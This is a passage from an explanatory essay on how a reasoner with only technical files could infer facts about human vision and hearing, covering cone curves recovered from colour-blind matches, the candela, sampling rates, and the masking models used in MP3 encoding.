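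The imaginary eye, with BA in place of A, fits the tables just as well. Two lights that produce equal responses in the real cones also do so in the imaginary ones, and the reverse is true because B has an inverse. The two eyes would make the same matches, so researchers could never tell them apart by testing more people with normal vision.

The overall height of each curve does not affect matches, so only six of the nine numbers are uncertain in a way that matters. The S cones hardly respond to long wavelengths, which makes s₁ practically zero and leaves five, but a reasoner might not know this. It could at least reject any matrix that gave a receptor a negative sensitivity, although a wide range of matrices would pass that test.

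### How colour-blind observers settle it

Some people have only two working types of cone. Protanopes lack L cones, deuteranopes lack M cones and tritanopes lack S cones. If their remaining cones are normal, they accept every match that other people make, and they also match some pairs of lights that look different to other people. These extra matches provide the missing information.

Suppose a protanope cannot distinguish two lights that other people can. Measure each light by the amounts of red, green and blue that match it for a normal observer, and let d = (d₁, d₂, d₃) be the difference between the two sets of amounts. The protanope's M and S cones must be responding equally to both lights, so:

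m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + m₃d₃ = 0

s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ = 0

A deuteranope's confusion gives a similar difference, e, that the L and S cones cannot detect. A tritanope's gives a difference f that the L and M cones cannot detect. The L coefficients therefore have to satisfy two equations, one with e and one with f. Two such equations determine three unknowns apart from their overall scale, and the solution is the cross product of the two differences:

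(l₁, l₂, l₃) ∝ e × f

(m₁, m₂, m₃) ∝ d × f

(s₁, s₂, s₃) ∝ d × e

In principle, researchers can recover the shapes of all three cone curves, but not their heights, by finding one pair of colours for each kind of colour blindness that people with that kind confuse. Real matches are noisy, so researchers use many of them.

Wandell, Goossens and Brainard (2024) show in *Deriving the cone fundamentals* that the L, M and S curves can be derived from the colour matches of dichromats, people with only two cone types, without data from normal observers. Matches by a protanope depend only on the M and S curves, and those by a deuteranope only on L and S. S is the only curve that can be built from both sets of data, and comparing the other pairs of dichromats gives L and M in the same way. The method works without knowing which three lights the experimenters used.

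All this assumes that colour-blind people have lost one type of cone and kept two normal ones. Brainard and Stockman note that some have a hybrid pigment instead, but genetic tests can now identify people who fit the assumption.

A reasoner that knew some biology might still make progress without data from colour-blind people. The absorption curves of visual pigments have nearly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of wavelength, so it could look for the matrix that made the three curves most alike in shape, after correcting for the yellow pigments in front of the cones. A domain-restricted AI trained only on physics would probably not know enough to try this.

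### Why people have three cone types

The peaks of the recovered curves are unevenly spaced because the L and M pigments are slightly different copies of one ancestral pigment. An engineer designing a three-colour sensor would probably space them more evenly. *The effect of a short-wave filtering contact lens on color appearance* uses peak sensitivities of 558.9 nm for the L pigment, 530.3 nm for M and 430.7 nm for S. The S and M peaks are almost 100 nm apart, while the M and L peaks are less than 30 nm apart.

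The common ancestor of vertebrates probably had four types of cone pigment, according to *Color vision diversity and significance in primates*. Many birds and reptiles that are active by day still have four, but placental mammals kept only two, so most mammals see colour with two types of cone. *Howler monkey foraging ecology suggests convergent evolution of routine trichromacy* links this loss to long periods of nocturnal life.

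In the ancestors of Old World monkeys, apes and humans, the gene for the long-wavelength pigment was duplicated on the X chromosome. Mutations then made the pigments from the two copies sensitive to different wavelengths. The genes lie next to each other and are still 98 per cent alike, according to *Color Perception in Protanomalous Female Macaca fascicularis*. They can therefore misalign when chromosomes exchange segments, and one of them can be lost or damaged. Males have only one X chromosome, so they have no spare copy. The duplication gave people their third cone type, but it also led to the colour blindness of most of the observers who make it possible to separate the curves.

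A reasoner probably could not have predicted three cone types with any confidence from evolutionary theory, which does not require a toolmaker to have descended from monkeys that picked fruit by day. Most monkeys in the Americas have a single cone-pigment gene on the X chromosome, in several versions, so only some females have three cone types. Howler monkeys are an exception because the gene duplicated separately in their lineage, and *Loss of Olfactory Receptor Genes Coincides with the Acquisition of Full Trichromatic Vision in Primates* concludes that full three-cone vision arose twice among primates. This suggests that a third type is useful to some fruit- and leaf-eating animals. But *Gene conversion and purifying selection shape nucleotide variation*, a study of gibbons, describes a shift among researchers towards the view that its value depends on an animal's surroundings.

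The cone proportions are even harder to predict. People have about two L cones for every M cone, whereas rhesus macaques have equal numbers, and *Variation and heritability of retinal cone ratios in a free‐ranging population* calls the human ratio an unsolved puzzle. A reasoner that had separated the cone curves might get a hint of the ratio from V(λ), which gives L cones more weight than M cones, but the extra weight could also come from stronger signals per L cone.

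### Three channels for an eye with four receptors

A reasoner that has only pixel files cannot use the shapes of the curves and must rely on the number of channels. Three channels suit an eye with three types of receptor, but a species with four types might also use three channels if four-channel screens cost more, and might not mind seeing some wrong colours. For decades, people with three cone types watched black-and-white television, which had one channel. There can also be more channels than receptor types, as in colour printers, which commonly use four inks.

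A species with only two receptor types is less likely to have used three channels, because it could match almost any colour it saw with two lights. Three channels are therefore better evidence that the makers had at least three receptor types than that they had exactly three.

Suppose theory leaves two, three and four types equally likely. Suppose also that a species with three types would adopt three channels with probability 0.9, and a species with two types with probability 0.02. These figures are guesses. The result then depends on how readily a species with four types would accept a cheaper screen:

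| Chance that a four-type species uses three channels | Probability of three types | Probability of four types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 74% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 49% | 49% |

An account of the matching experiments would remove most of this doubt. If Wright's observers had had four types of cone active in daylight, they generally could not have made a match by adjusting three lights. The tables alone are slightly weaker evidence, because a species with four types might have published tables for a simplified observer.

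### The Bayer filter

Most digital cameras measure only one colour at each point on the sensor, through a mosaic of tiny filters that Bryce Bayer of Eastman Kodak patented in 1976. The mosaic repeats a square of two green filters, one red and one blue, and software estimates the two missing colours at each point. Bayer used twice as many green filters as red or blue because the eye sees fine detail mainly through differences in brightness, to which green contributes most.

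The pattern is visible in raw camera files, where two of every four sites have similar values, and people in a contest have decoded it from unlabelled data. The doubled green is only limited evidence of how the eye works, because with three colours in a square of four sites, one colour had to appear twice. Only the choice of which colour to repeat could reflect the eye, and a choice among three equally likely options can supply at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of information.

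Even this small clue has another explanation. Green lies between red and blue in the spectrum, so a green measurement is often a good guide to both. An engineer building a camera for a machine might double the green measurements just to make the missing values easier to estimate.

### The candela

The International System of Units (SI) would be harder to leave out of a physics-only training set than files and colour tables, and one of its seven base units depends on human vision. The candela measures the intensity of light as people see it. According to BIPM's *SI unit* page, its definition fixes the luminous efficacy of radiation with a frequency of 540 × 10¹² hertz at exactly 683 lumens per watt. The lumen measures the total flow of visible light.

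Earlier definitions of the unit of luminous intensity used a candle, then a pentane lamp, and then glowing platinum. The present form of the definition dates from 1979. NMIJ's *Standards for the SI Base Units* calls luminous intensity the only psychophysical quantity in the SI, meaning that it relates a physical stimulus to a sensation.

A reasoner could convert 540 THz to a wavelength of 555 nm without knowing anything about people. LNE, the French national metrology laboratory, says the daylight-adapted eye is most efficient at this wavelength. Someone who wondered why physicists needed both watts and lumens might work out that the makers of these units had a detector that responded differently to different frequencies and was sensitive near 540 THz.

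The definition contains little else about the eye. The number 683 mainly preserves the size of the older unit, which derives from candles. The single frequency gives one point on the brightness curve, but not the curve's width or the number of receptor types that contribute to it. The definition alone also does not establish that this point is a peak. Electropedia notes that the same definition covers daylight, twilight and night vision, and the rods that people use at night are most sensitive at a shorter wavelength.

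Sensitivity near 555 nm is also fairly predictable. Sunlight at the Earth's surface is strong at that wavelength and water is transparent to it, so a reasoner that knew the makers' star and planet might have guessed something close. The candela would be better evidence that the makers had eyes than of any trait that could easily have been different.

### A colour that RGB cannot express

Ordinary light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L cones, S cones or both, because the M curve lies between the other two and overlaps them. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to stimulate M cones alone by aiming light at individual cells. They first mapped the types of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each participant's retina. They then tracked eye movements with infrared light and delivered about 100,000 tiny laser pulses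 a second to chosen cones. They named the colour of pure M-cone stimulation "olo".

Five people made 222 colour matches across all the experiments. When they compared olo with nearly pure light of 501 to 512 nm, the most vivid teal available, they all had to add white to olo to make the two match, which placed olo outside the range of natural colours. They rated its saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the teal lights. As a control, the researchers sometimes moved each pulse two cones away from its target, and the colour shifted back towards the laser's colour.

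The participants did not see pure olo. Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light captured by cones went to the target cells, and the rest went to their neighbours. Three of the five participants were also co-authors, although they did not know which condition they were seeing. Needing to add white is still strong evidence, because no ordinary light could have required it.

An sRGB file has no code for olo. Matching it would take a negative amount of red light, and software normally replaces negative values with zero. Many natural colours, including the most vivid teals, also have no sRGB code. A screen with purer lights could show more of those colours, but adding more lights would never produce olo, because any ordinary light that stimulates the M cones also stimulates other cones.

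A reasoner that had recovered the cone curves could have predicted that such a colour was possible, and roughly which wavelengths would come closest to it. But the curves only determine which lights look the same, so it could not have learned from them what the colour looks like. Participants called it "teal", "green" and "blue-greenish".

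## Audio sampling rates and the range of human hearing

An uncompressed sound file is a list of measurements of a sound wave, with a header that gives the number of measurements per second and the number of binary digits in each. On a compact disc (CD), these numbers are 44,100 and 16. The colour standards include tables of what people see, but the sound file has no comparable data about hearing.

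### The sampling theorem

According to the sampling theorem, if a signal contains only frequencies below B, 2B evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it exactly. A rate of 44,100 samples per second can therefore preserve all frequencies below 22,050 Hz.

The limit is half the sampling rate because a tone above it produces the same samples as a tone below it. Let R be the rate, so that sample number n comes at time n/R. A tone of frequency f then gives the samples cos(2πfn/R), and a tone of frequency R − f gives:

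cos(2π(R − f)n/R) = cos(2πn − 2πfn/R) = cos(2πfn/R)

On a CD, a tone of 30,000 Hz, which people can't hear, would produce the same samples as one of 14,100 Hz, which most young people can. Recording equipment therefore has to filter out the high frequencies before sampling. No real filter can pass one frequency in full and block the next entirely, so engineers need a gap between the highest frequency they want to keep and the highest one the sampling rate can capture. If they want to keep everything up to 20,000 Hz, the CD's limit of 22,050 Hz leaves a gap of 2,050 Hz.

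### The upper limit of hearing

The usual figure of 20,000 Hz for young ears is rounded, and the true limit depends on how loud the sound is. *Extended High Frequency in Hearing and Speech* (Jacewicz, Alexander and Fox, 2023) gives the human range as 31 to 17,600 Hz for sounds of 60 decibels (dB), roughly the level of conversation. It cites a test in which only three of six adults could hear 20,000 Hz at 91 dB. *Hearing threshold for pure tones above 20 kHz* (Ashihara, Kurakata and colleagues, 2006) found that a few listeners could hear 24,000 Hz at 88 dB or more, but none could hear 26,000 Hz. The CD limit is therefore slightly too low for some people, if the sound is loud enough.

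Age strongly affects whether people can hear the highest frequencies. In *Effect of age-related extended high frequency hearing loss on the subjective impressions*, a study of dental drill noise, researchers played people only the part of the sound above 15,000 Hz. Twenty of the 25 teenagers could hear it, but none of the 14 older adults could. Engineers chose the CD sampling rate to suit the buyers with the best hearing, so inferring typical hearing from that rate would overestimate what most people can hear.

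### Three samples per television line

In the late 1970s, video recorders were the only readily available machines that could store a useful length of digital sound. An adaptor encoded the samples as a television picture, so the recorder needed little modification to store them.

A television picture of that period consisted of horizontal lines, sent in two halves called fields, one with the odd lines and one with the even lines. The American system had 525 lines and 60 fields per second, and the European one had 625 lines and 50 fields. Some lines were blank and could not hold samples. Columbia University's *Explanation of 44.1 kHz CD sampling rate* subtracts these, which leaves 245 lines per field in the American system and 294 in the European one. With three samples per line for each stereo channel, the two systems give the same rate:

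3 × 245 × 60 = 44,100

3 × 294 × 50 = 44,100

For the rates to agree, the numbers of lines have to be in the ratio 5 to 6, so they can be written as 5k and 6k. The rate is then 3 × 5k × 60 = 900k, so engineers who wanted one rate for both systems had to choose a multiple of 900. Human hearing required more than 40,000, and k = 45 would have provided 40,500. The exact figure of 44,100 comes from television, since the engineers used k = 49, the largest value for which the American system had enough lines.

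A reasoner that worked out this history could also estimate a minimum for the highest frequency the makers could hear. Two samples per line would have given 29,400 per second and kept frequencies up to 14,700 Hz. If the engineers used as few samples as they could, two were not enough, and the makers' upper limit was probably between 14,700 and 22,050 Hz. But three samples may have been the most that would fit, in which case the makers might have been able to hear higher frequencies than the standard kept. Willcocks (1978), in *Some Notes on Digital Audio Topics*, describes a common layout with nine 13-bit numbers on each line, a third of them for correcting errors, and attributes this layout to limited bandwidth.

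The field rates of 60 and 50 matched the frequencies of mains electricity in America and Europe, so the CD rate is a multiple of both. This is only weak evidence about mains frequencies, because every multiple of 300 has the same property. If a reasoner already knows that the makers like to round to hundreds, one in three candidate rates would be a multiple of 300, so this property provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. The number also equals 2² × 3² × 5² × 7², the product of the squares of the first four primes, which could mislead a mathematically minded reasoner into thinking that someone chose it for that reason.

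A sampling rate of 44,056 Hz would be a better clue to television than 44,100 Hz. American colour television runs at about 59.94 fields per second instead of 60, which lowers the sampling rate from 44,100 to 44,056 Hz. IASA's *Common Systems and Characteristics*, a guide for sound archives, lists the lower rate for home recorders that used the American colour system. Nothing about human hearing would explain this rate, but its ratio to 44,100 is almost exactly 1,000 to 1,001, and someone could find the same ratio between the 29.97 and 30 frames per second of video files.

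### Telephones and studios

Someone who had only telephone recordings would greatly underestimate the range of human hearing. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, specifies 8,000 samples per second in its recommendation *Pulse Code Modulation (PCM) of Voice Frequencies* (1988), which is still in force. This rate excludes everything above 4,000 Hz. Early digital telephones carried only 300 to 3,400 Hz. Voran's *Listener Ratings of Speech Passbands* attributes this narrower range to the need to work with the older analogue network.

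The designers of that network knew that people could hear higher frequencies. *Transmitted Frequency Range for Circuits in Broad-Band Systems* (1937), a Bell System paper, describes the width of a channel as a compromise between faithful speech and cost. People can understand speech without most of its energy. *The Lenkurt Demodulator* (1964), a publication for telephone engineers, reports that removing everything below 1,000 Hz would leave only 17 per cent of the energy of speech but 86 per cent of its "articulation", a measure of how accurately listeners recognise speech sounds. Removing everything above 1,000 Hz would leave 83 per cent of the energy but only 42 per cent of the articulation.

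Heffner and Heffner (2008), in *High-Frequency Hearing*, conclude that people use the two octaves above the telephone's limit, from 4,000 to 16,000 Hz, mainly to locate sounds and don't need them to understand speech. The telephone's sampling rate is therefore better evidence of what people need for conversation than of what they can hear.

Professional audio and video use 48,000 samples per second. According to TV Technology's *Digital Audio Sample Rates*, television greatly influenced this choice too. The rate gives a whole number of samples per picture at 24, 25 or 30 pictures per second, whereas 44,100 gives 1,837.5 samples per picture at 24 pictures per second.

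### Tests of high-resolution audio

Some music formats use 96,000 or 192,000 samples per second, enough to capture frequencies up to 48,000 or 96,000 Hz. A reasoner that assumed the makers could hear everything in their recordings might conclude that they could hear frequencies as high as bats can.

Meyer and Moran (2007), in *Audibility of a CD-Standard A/D/A Loop*, tested whether listeners could tell high-resolution audio from CD-quality audio. They played high-resolution discs either directly or through a converter that reduced the sound to CD quality. The listeners included recording engineers and keen amateurs, some of them using very expensive equipment. Listeners answered correctly in 276 of 554 trials, or 49.8 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

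*A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) combined that experiment with 17 others and found 6,736 correct answers in 12,645 trials, or 53.3 per cent. If listeners guessed whenever they couldn't hear the difference, they heard it in about 6.5 per cent of trials. Scientific American's *Human Ears Can Hear Better-Than-CD Quality (Just Barely)* gives a score of 60 per cent for studies that trained their listeners first, which would mean those listeners heard the difference in about a fifth of trials.

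The total is far too large to be luck, but flaws in the experiments could explain it. Small studies that found nothing may have gone unpublished, as Reiss acknowledges, and Stereophile's *Hi-Rez Audio Distinguished in Blind Testing* (2019) reports complaints of cherry-picking. Meyer and Moran's test also had problems, since some of their discs may not have contained any very high frequencies.

Even if trained listeners can tell the formats apart, they may not be hearing anything above 22,050 Hz. The filters that remove high frequencies can slightly blur the timing of the sounds that remain, and imperfect equipment can turn inaudible tones into audible distortion. Reiss considers the cause unknown.

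High-resolution formats can also sell for reasons unrelated to their sampling rates. Meyer and Moran thought nearly all the high-resolution discs sounded better than most CDs and attributed this to the care engineers took with recordings for a small, demanding market. They believed the same recordings would have sounded just as good on a CD.

### Estimating the limit from several rates

| Samples per second | Highest possible frequency | Typical use |
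|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4,000 Hz | telephone speech |
| 16,000 | 8,000 Hz | wideband telephone speech |
| 44,100 | 22,050 Hz | music on CD |
| 48,000 | 24,000 Hz | video and studio sound |
| 96,000 | 48,000 Hz | high-resolution music |
| 192,000 | 96,000 Hz | high-resolution music |

The CD sampling rate alone gives only a weak upper bound on the makers' hearing. Among land vertebrates, the highest audible frequency ranges from below 5,000 Hz in reptiles to about 115,000 Hz in some bats, a span of 4.5 octaves. If the makers' limit could be anywhere in that range, with every octave equally likely, a bound of 22,050 Hz narrows it to 2.1 octaves, a gain of log₂(4.5/2.1), or about 1.1 bits.

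The telephone formats can improve the estimate because they show how much of the frequency range engineers leave for filters. Ordinary digital telephony keeps frequencies up to 3,400 of a possible 4,000 Hz, or 85 per cent. The wideband version keeps 7,000 of 8,000 Hz, or 87.5 per cent, according to the ITU. If the designers of music formats left similar margins, they meant the CD to carry frequencies up to about 18,700 to 19,300 Hz, and the studio format up to about 20,400 to 21,000 Hz. These figures are close to the upper limit of hearing in young people.

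The method works only if the reasoner chooses the right rates. It has to recognise that telephone engineers used a low rate to save money, perhaps by noticing that the files with 8,000 samples per second contain only speech. It also has to set aside the two highest rates, which are exactly two and four times the studio rate and so look more like multiples of an existing standard than new estimates of what people can hear. The CD and studio rates are better candidates because they differ by only 9 per cent, even though they suited different machines.

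### Bit depth and loudness

A 16-bit sample can have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different values. The ratio between the full range and a single step, in decibels, is:

20 log₁₀ 65,536 ≈ 96 dB

Each extra bit doubles the number of values and adds about 6 dB of range. One could infer that the makers cared about differences in loudness of up to roughly 96 dB, a ratio of about four billion to one in intensity. Reiss notes that the full range of human hearing may exceed 100 dB, but people seldom use all of it at once. Meyer and Moran's listeners could hear the CD format's background noise when nothing was playing and the volume was at least 14 dB above normal. At that setting, music was unpleasantly and often unbearably loud.

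Sixteen bits is also convenient for computers, which usually handle bits in groups of eight. Eight bits would have given 48 dB and 24 bits 144 dB, so a designer who wanted a multiple of eight had few choices. Some earlier digital recorders used 13 or 14 bits, which gave about 78 or 84 dB, and people still bought them. The bit depth also gives only the size of the loudness range, not the level where it begins, because a file doesn't record how loud its makers played it.

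Telephone samples have only eight bits, but their values are closer together for quiet sounds than for loud ones, much as sRGB has finer steps near black. This spacing suits the ear, which is more sensitive to ratios of loudness than to absolute differences. It would also suit a machine transcribing speech, because quiet sounds are common in speech and evenly spaced values would record them badly.

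### Head size and the hearing of other mammals

A reasoner that knew the makers were mammals with large heads could have predicted the highest frequency they could hear fairly well without any sound files. Mammals locate sounds partly by comparing loudness at the two ears, since the head shields the farther ear. Low-frequency sounds have long wavelengths and bend around a small head with almost no loss, so a small mammal has to hear very high frequencies to use this cue. High frequencies also let mammals use their outer ears to help tell whether a sound comes from in front or behind.

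Heffner and Heffner (2016), in *The Evolution of Mammalian Sound Localization*, measure head size by the time sound takes to travel round the head from ear to ear. Across 69 species, head size has a correlation of −0.79 with the highest frequency audible at 60 dB, so it accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation in that frequency. The human limit of 17,600 Hz is close to the trend.

Researchers once thought that the upper limit of human hearing was unusually low because our ears had adapted to speech. *Functional interaural distance and high-frequency hearing in the elephant* (Heffner and Heffner, 1981) describes the first hearing test of a mammal larger than a human. A seven-year-old Indian elephant in a Kansas zoo learned to press one button with her trunk when she heard a tone and another when she didn't. At 60 dB, she could hear only up to 10,500 Hz. This is good evidence for the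 head-size explanation, because the trend towards lower limits in mammals with larger heads still held, even though her head was much larger than any in the earlier data.

The exceptions mostly fit the explanation too. Naked mole-rats have tiny heads but hear only up to about 12,800 Hz, and they cannot locate brief sounds, an ability that would be of little use in a tunnel. *Ear Structures of the Naked Mole-Rat, Heterocephalus glaber, and Its Relatives* reports that a model based on the size of their middle ears predicts an upper limit of 99,700 Hz, so ear anatomy alone can be a poor guide to hearing range. Bats that navigate by echoes hear about half an octave higher than their head size predicts.

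Evolutionary theory does not require toolmakers to be mammals, however. Birds also need to locate sounds, but Heffner and Heffner put the upper limit of birds' hearing at only 8,000 to 12,000 Hz. If intelligent birds had stored their music on the same video recorders, two samples per line, or 29,400 per second, would have been enough. The same rate would have suited elephants, so a reasoner could not have used it to tell whether the makers were birds or elephants.

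## Audio compression and what the human ear misses

A minute of sound takes up about 10.6 megabytes on a CD and just under 1 megabyte as an MP3 file at 128,000 bits per second. MP3 saves most of this space by storing sounds less precisely where people are unlikely to notice. This requires a much more detailed account of human hearing than the rough upper limit implied by the CD sampling rate. The account mainly covers masking, in which one sound makes another sound close to it in frequency or time inaudible. Most of this account is in the software that makes MP3 files, which the standard does not specify, so a reasoner's chances of learning about human hearing from MP3 depend heavily on which materials it has.

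### Critical bands and the Bark scale

The cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear, separates frequencies along its length, and each fibre of the auditory nerve responds to a narrow range of them. Sounds mask each other most when they fall in the same range. In 1940 Harvey Fletcher of Bell Labs described the width of these ranges. He asked people to detect a tone in a band of noise. Widening the band made the tone harder to hear, but only up to a certain width, which he called the critical band.

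The Bark scale numbers frequencies so that each critical band is one unit wide. A common formula for it, with f in hertz and the arctangents in radians, is:

z = 13 arctan(0.00076 f) + 3.5 arctan((f/7500)²)

On the Bark scale, 1,000 Hz is at 8.51 and 10,000 Hz is at 22.42. One Bark covers about 100 Hz at the bottom of the scale, about 160 Hz around 1,000 Hz and more than 2,000 Hz around 10,000 Hz.

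Other ways of measuring the ear's filters give narrower widths. He, Stevenson and Escabí (2023), in *Two stages of bandwidth scaling drives efficient neural coding of natural sounds*, use this formula for the width in hertz:

b(f) = 24.7 (4.37 f/1000 + 1)

It gives 133 Hz at 1,000 Hz, fairly close to the Bark value, but only 36 Hz at 100 Hz, about a third of the Bark value there.

### How an MP3 encoder works

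The encoder splits the sound into 32 equal frequency bands and then splits each band into 18. This gives 576 frequency lines, each about 38 Hz wide at the CD sampling rate.

Next it needs to know which sounds are too faint to hear. The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which someone can hear a tone when nothing else is playing. The usual approximation, in dB and with f in kilohertz, is:

T(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

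In the formula for the threshold of hearing, the first term raises the threshold for low notes, the last raises it for very high ones, and the middle term lowers it around 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive. *Absolute Threshold of Hearing*, a section of a textbook on audio coding, describes the curve as that of a young listener with acute hearing. The encoder also needs an assumed playback level, because listeners set their own volume. One of the standard's example models sets the loudest possible sound at 96 dB.

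The threshold in quiet is of limited use on its own because, as the same textbook's section on *Critical Bands* explains, the real threshold changes from moment to moment with the sounds that are playing. The encoder therefore works out how far each loud component raises the threshold around it. Noise hides a tone better than a tone hides noise, so the encoder also has to estimate whether a component is a tone or noise. An early method, which the patent *Perceptual coding of audio signals* sets out to improve, measures how flat the spectrum is within each critical band. The example model that MP3 encoders usually follow checks how well each frequency can be predicted from the sound just before it, because a steady tone is more predictable than noise.

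Adding these effects together gives the permitted noise for each band. This noise comes from rounding, because the encoder stores each value as a multiple of a quantization step. Larger steps need fewer bits but leave larger errors.

Two nested loops then choose the steps. The inner loop enlarges them until the result fits the available bits. The outer loop measures the noise in each band, makes the steps finer in any band with too much, and runs the inner loop again. If there are too few bits to do this for every band, some audible noise remains. Finally, the encoder gives the most common values the shortest codes, which saves more space without losing any information.

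### A tone at 1,000 Hz

The simpler of the standard's two example models is easy to follow by hand. For a pure tone with a level of X dB at z Bark, the threshold at the tone's own frequency is:

X − 6.025 − 0.275 z

As frequency rises above the tone, the threshold falls by 17 dB over the first Bark and by 17 − 0.15X dB over each Bark after that. As frequency drops below the tone, the threshold falls by 0.4X + 6 dB over the first Bark and by 17 dB over each Bark after that. The model includes no masking more than 3 Bark below the tone or 8 Bark above it.

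A 1,000 Hz tone at 70 dB, roughly the level of a vacuum cleaner, raises the threshold as follows:

| Frequency | Distance from the tone | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the tone playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | −3.8 Bark | 6.3 dB | 6.3 dB |
| 750 Hz | −1.7 Bark | 4.5 dB | 15.4 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 3.4 dB | 61.6 dB |
| 1,250 Hz | +1.5 Bark | 2.5 dB | 41.6 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | +4.6 Bark | −0.3 dB | 21.3 dB |

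A second tone at 20 dB would be inaudible at 2,000 Hz, an octave above the first, but audible at 500 Hz, an octave below it. Masking spreads mainly to higher frequencies, and it spreads further as the masking sound gets louder.

The example also shows why MP3 divides the spectrum so finely. Simpler versions of the format use only the 32 equal bands. At 48,000 samples per second, one of these bands covers 750 to 1,500 Hz. Rounding noise fills the whole band, so the encoder has to keep it below the threshold at the bottom edge, about 15 dB. That is 55 dB below the tone and takes nine bits per sample. At the CD sampling rate, the MP3 band around the tone covers only 919 to 1,148 Hz, and the threshold there is at least 43 dB. The noise therefore needs to be only 27 dB below the tone, which would take about five bits per sample with the same rounding method.

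### The standard fixes only the decoder

ISO/IEC's *Coding of moving pictures and associated audio for digital storage media* (1993), the international standard that defines MP3, does not require any of these masking calculations. Its binding parts describe the compressed file and how to turn it back into sound. The introduction states that the encoder algorithm "is not standardized". Annexes A and B, which contain diagrams and tables for the decoder, are binding. Annexes C and D, which describe a possible encoder and the two example hearing models, are for information only.

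An encoder with no model of hearing could therefore produce valid MP3 files, though they would sound worse for their size. Programmers could also improve their encoders for years without anyone having to replace an MP3 player.

### What the specification contains

ISO's *Coding of Moving Pictures and Associated Audio for Digital Storage Media* (1991), the committee's draft of the standard, explicitly defines masking as a "property of the human auditory system" and defines critical bands by the frequency selectivity of the human ear.

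If someone deleted those words, a reasoner would still have long tables of frequencies, Bark values and hearing thresholds. The values come from the two formulas above, worked out at different frequencies, although they look like measurements because the tables have as many as 132 rows and give two or three decimal places. The threshold column follows its formula until about 16,000 Hz and then stays at 68 dB. The tables therefore contain only about a dozen independent numbers, and the separate versions for different sampling rates add almost no new information.

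Those few numbers are still informative. The dip at 3,300 Hz is partly due to the ear canal, which resonates like a tube closed at one end. The length of such a tube is a quarter of the wavelength at which it resonates. With sound travelling at 343 metres per second, the calculation is:

343 / (4 × 3,300) = 0.026 metres

The result, 2.6 centimetres, is close to the length of an adult's ear canal. A reasoner could therefore get a rough measurement of human anatomy from a table about file compression, though it would have to guess that the detector was at the end of a tube, and the bones of the middle ear also affect the curve.

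Other numbers in the example models are engineering choices, though they look like facts about people. At 96,000 bits per second or more per channel, the simpler model lowers the whole threshold in quiet by 12 dB as a safety margin. In the other model, the usual one for MP3, noise masked by a 1,000 Hz tone must be 24.5 dB weaker than the tone in the general version and 29 dB weaker in the MP3 version.

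### What the decoder contains

A decoder has no table of thresholds and no masking formula. But it does have to know where the encoder's bands begin and end, because the encoder sets the precision of each band separately. At the CD sampling rate there are 21 of these bands, and their widths resemble those of the ear's filters:

| Near | MP3 band | One Bark | Filter width used by He and colleagues |
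|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 153 Hz | 100 Hz | 36 Hz |
| 1,000 Hz | 230 Hz | 160 Hz | 133 Hz |
| 4,000 Hz | 766 Hz | 700 Hz | 456 Hz |
| 10,000 Hz | 1,914 Hz | 2,100 Hz | 1,104 Hz |

A reasoner could infer from these bands that the makers distinguished low frequencies more finely than high ones. The exact widths are less reliable evidence, because the lowest bands are all four lines wide, which may only mean that the designers did not want to use bits to describe narrower ones.

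In the tables, the last band ends after 418 lines at 44,100 samples per second and after 384 lines at 48,000. Both endpoints convert to almost exactly 16,000 hertz, which suggests that the designers chose this frequency deliberately and cared less about sounds above it. They may have chosen it only roughly, though, since it is a round number.

The decoder can also switch from blocks of 576 samples, which last 13 milliseconds on a CD recording, to blocks of 192. Rounding noise spreads through a whole block, so a drumbeat near the end of a long block would have noise in front of it. Loud sounds can mask what comes just before them, but only for a few milliseconds. The short blocks suggest that the designers could hear noise that began about a hundredth of a second before the sound itself.

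Finally, the decoder raises each stored number to the power 4/3, so 1 stays 1, 2 becomes about 2.5, 8 becomes 16 and 9 becomes about 18.7. The gaps between values widen as the numbers grow, so loud components have larger rounding errors, as loud sounds do in telephone samples.

### What the files show

An MP3 file leaves out the detail the encoder discarded but stores the step sizes it used for rounding. Someone with MP3 files and a decoder could use these step sizes to work out how much noise the encoder allowed in each frequency band, since halving a step lowers the noise by about 6 dB.

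The reasoner could then look for moments when one tone was much louder than everything else. An encoder that followed the example above would allow 26 dB more noise at 1,250 Hz than at 750 Hz. If the same asymmetry appeared around thousands of tones at many frequencies, the reasoner could work out the main features of masking without seeing the model.

It would be hard to tell which features of a compressed file reflect human hearing and which reflect the encoder. At low bit rates, the encoder has too few bits to keep noise within the limit set by its model of hearing, although comparing the same music at several bit rates would help correct for this. Many encoders also remove the highest frequencies at low bit rates to leave more bits for the rest. As with decimal notation, more files don't always provide more evidence, because all the files made with one program repeat the choices of the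 few people who wrote it. Files from independently written encoders would be better evidence, but their programmers may still make similar choices because they often read the same textbooks.

A reasoner without a decoder would have a harder problem, because well-compressed data looks almost random. It would have to work out the codes, frequency lines and bands before it could measure any noise.

### AAC and Opus

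Advanced Audio Coding (AAC), a later format that the same committee standardised in 1997, also leaves the hearing model to the encoder. Opus, an internet standard from 2012, combines a method for speech with one for music. The table compares the bands each format uses for music in long blocks. The MP3 and AAC figures are for the CD sampling rate, and the Opus figures are for 48,000 samples per second.

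| Format | Bands | Narrowest | Widest | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 21 | 153 Hz | 2,909 Hz | 16,000 Hz |
| AAC | 49 | 86 Hz | 2,067 Hz | 22,050 Hz |
| Opus | 21 | 200 Hz | 4,400 Hz | 20,000 Hz |

AAC's frequency bands reflect human hearing less accurately than MP3's. Above about 6,900 Hz, every band except the last is 689 Hz wide, whereas the ear's filters keep getting wider as frequency rises. Someone who had only an AAC decoder to study might conclude that people hear differences between high notes much better than they do.

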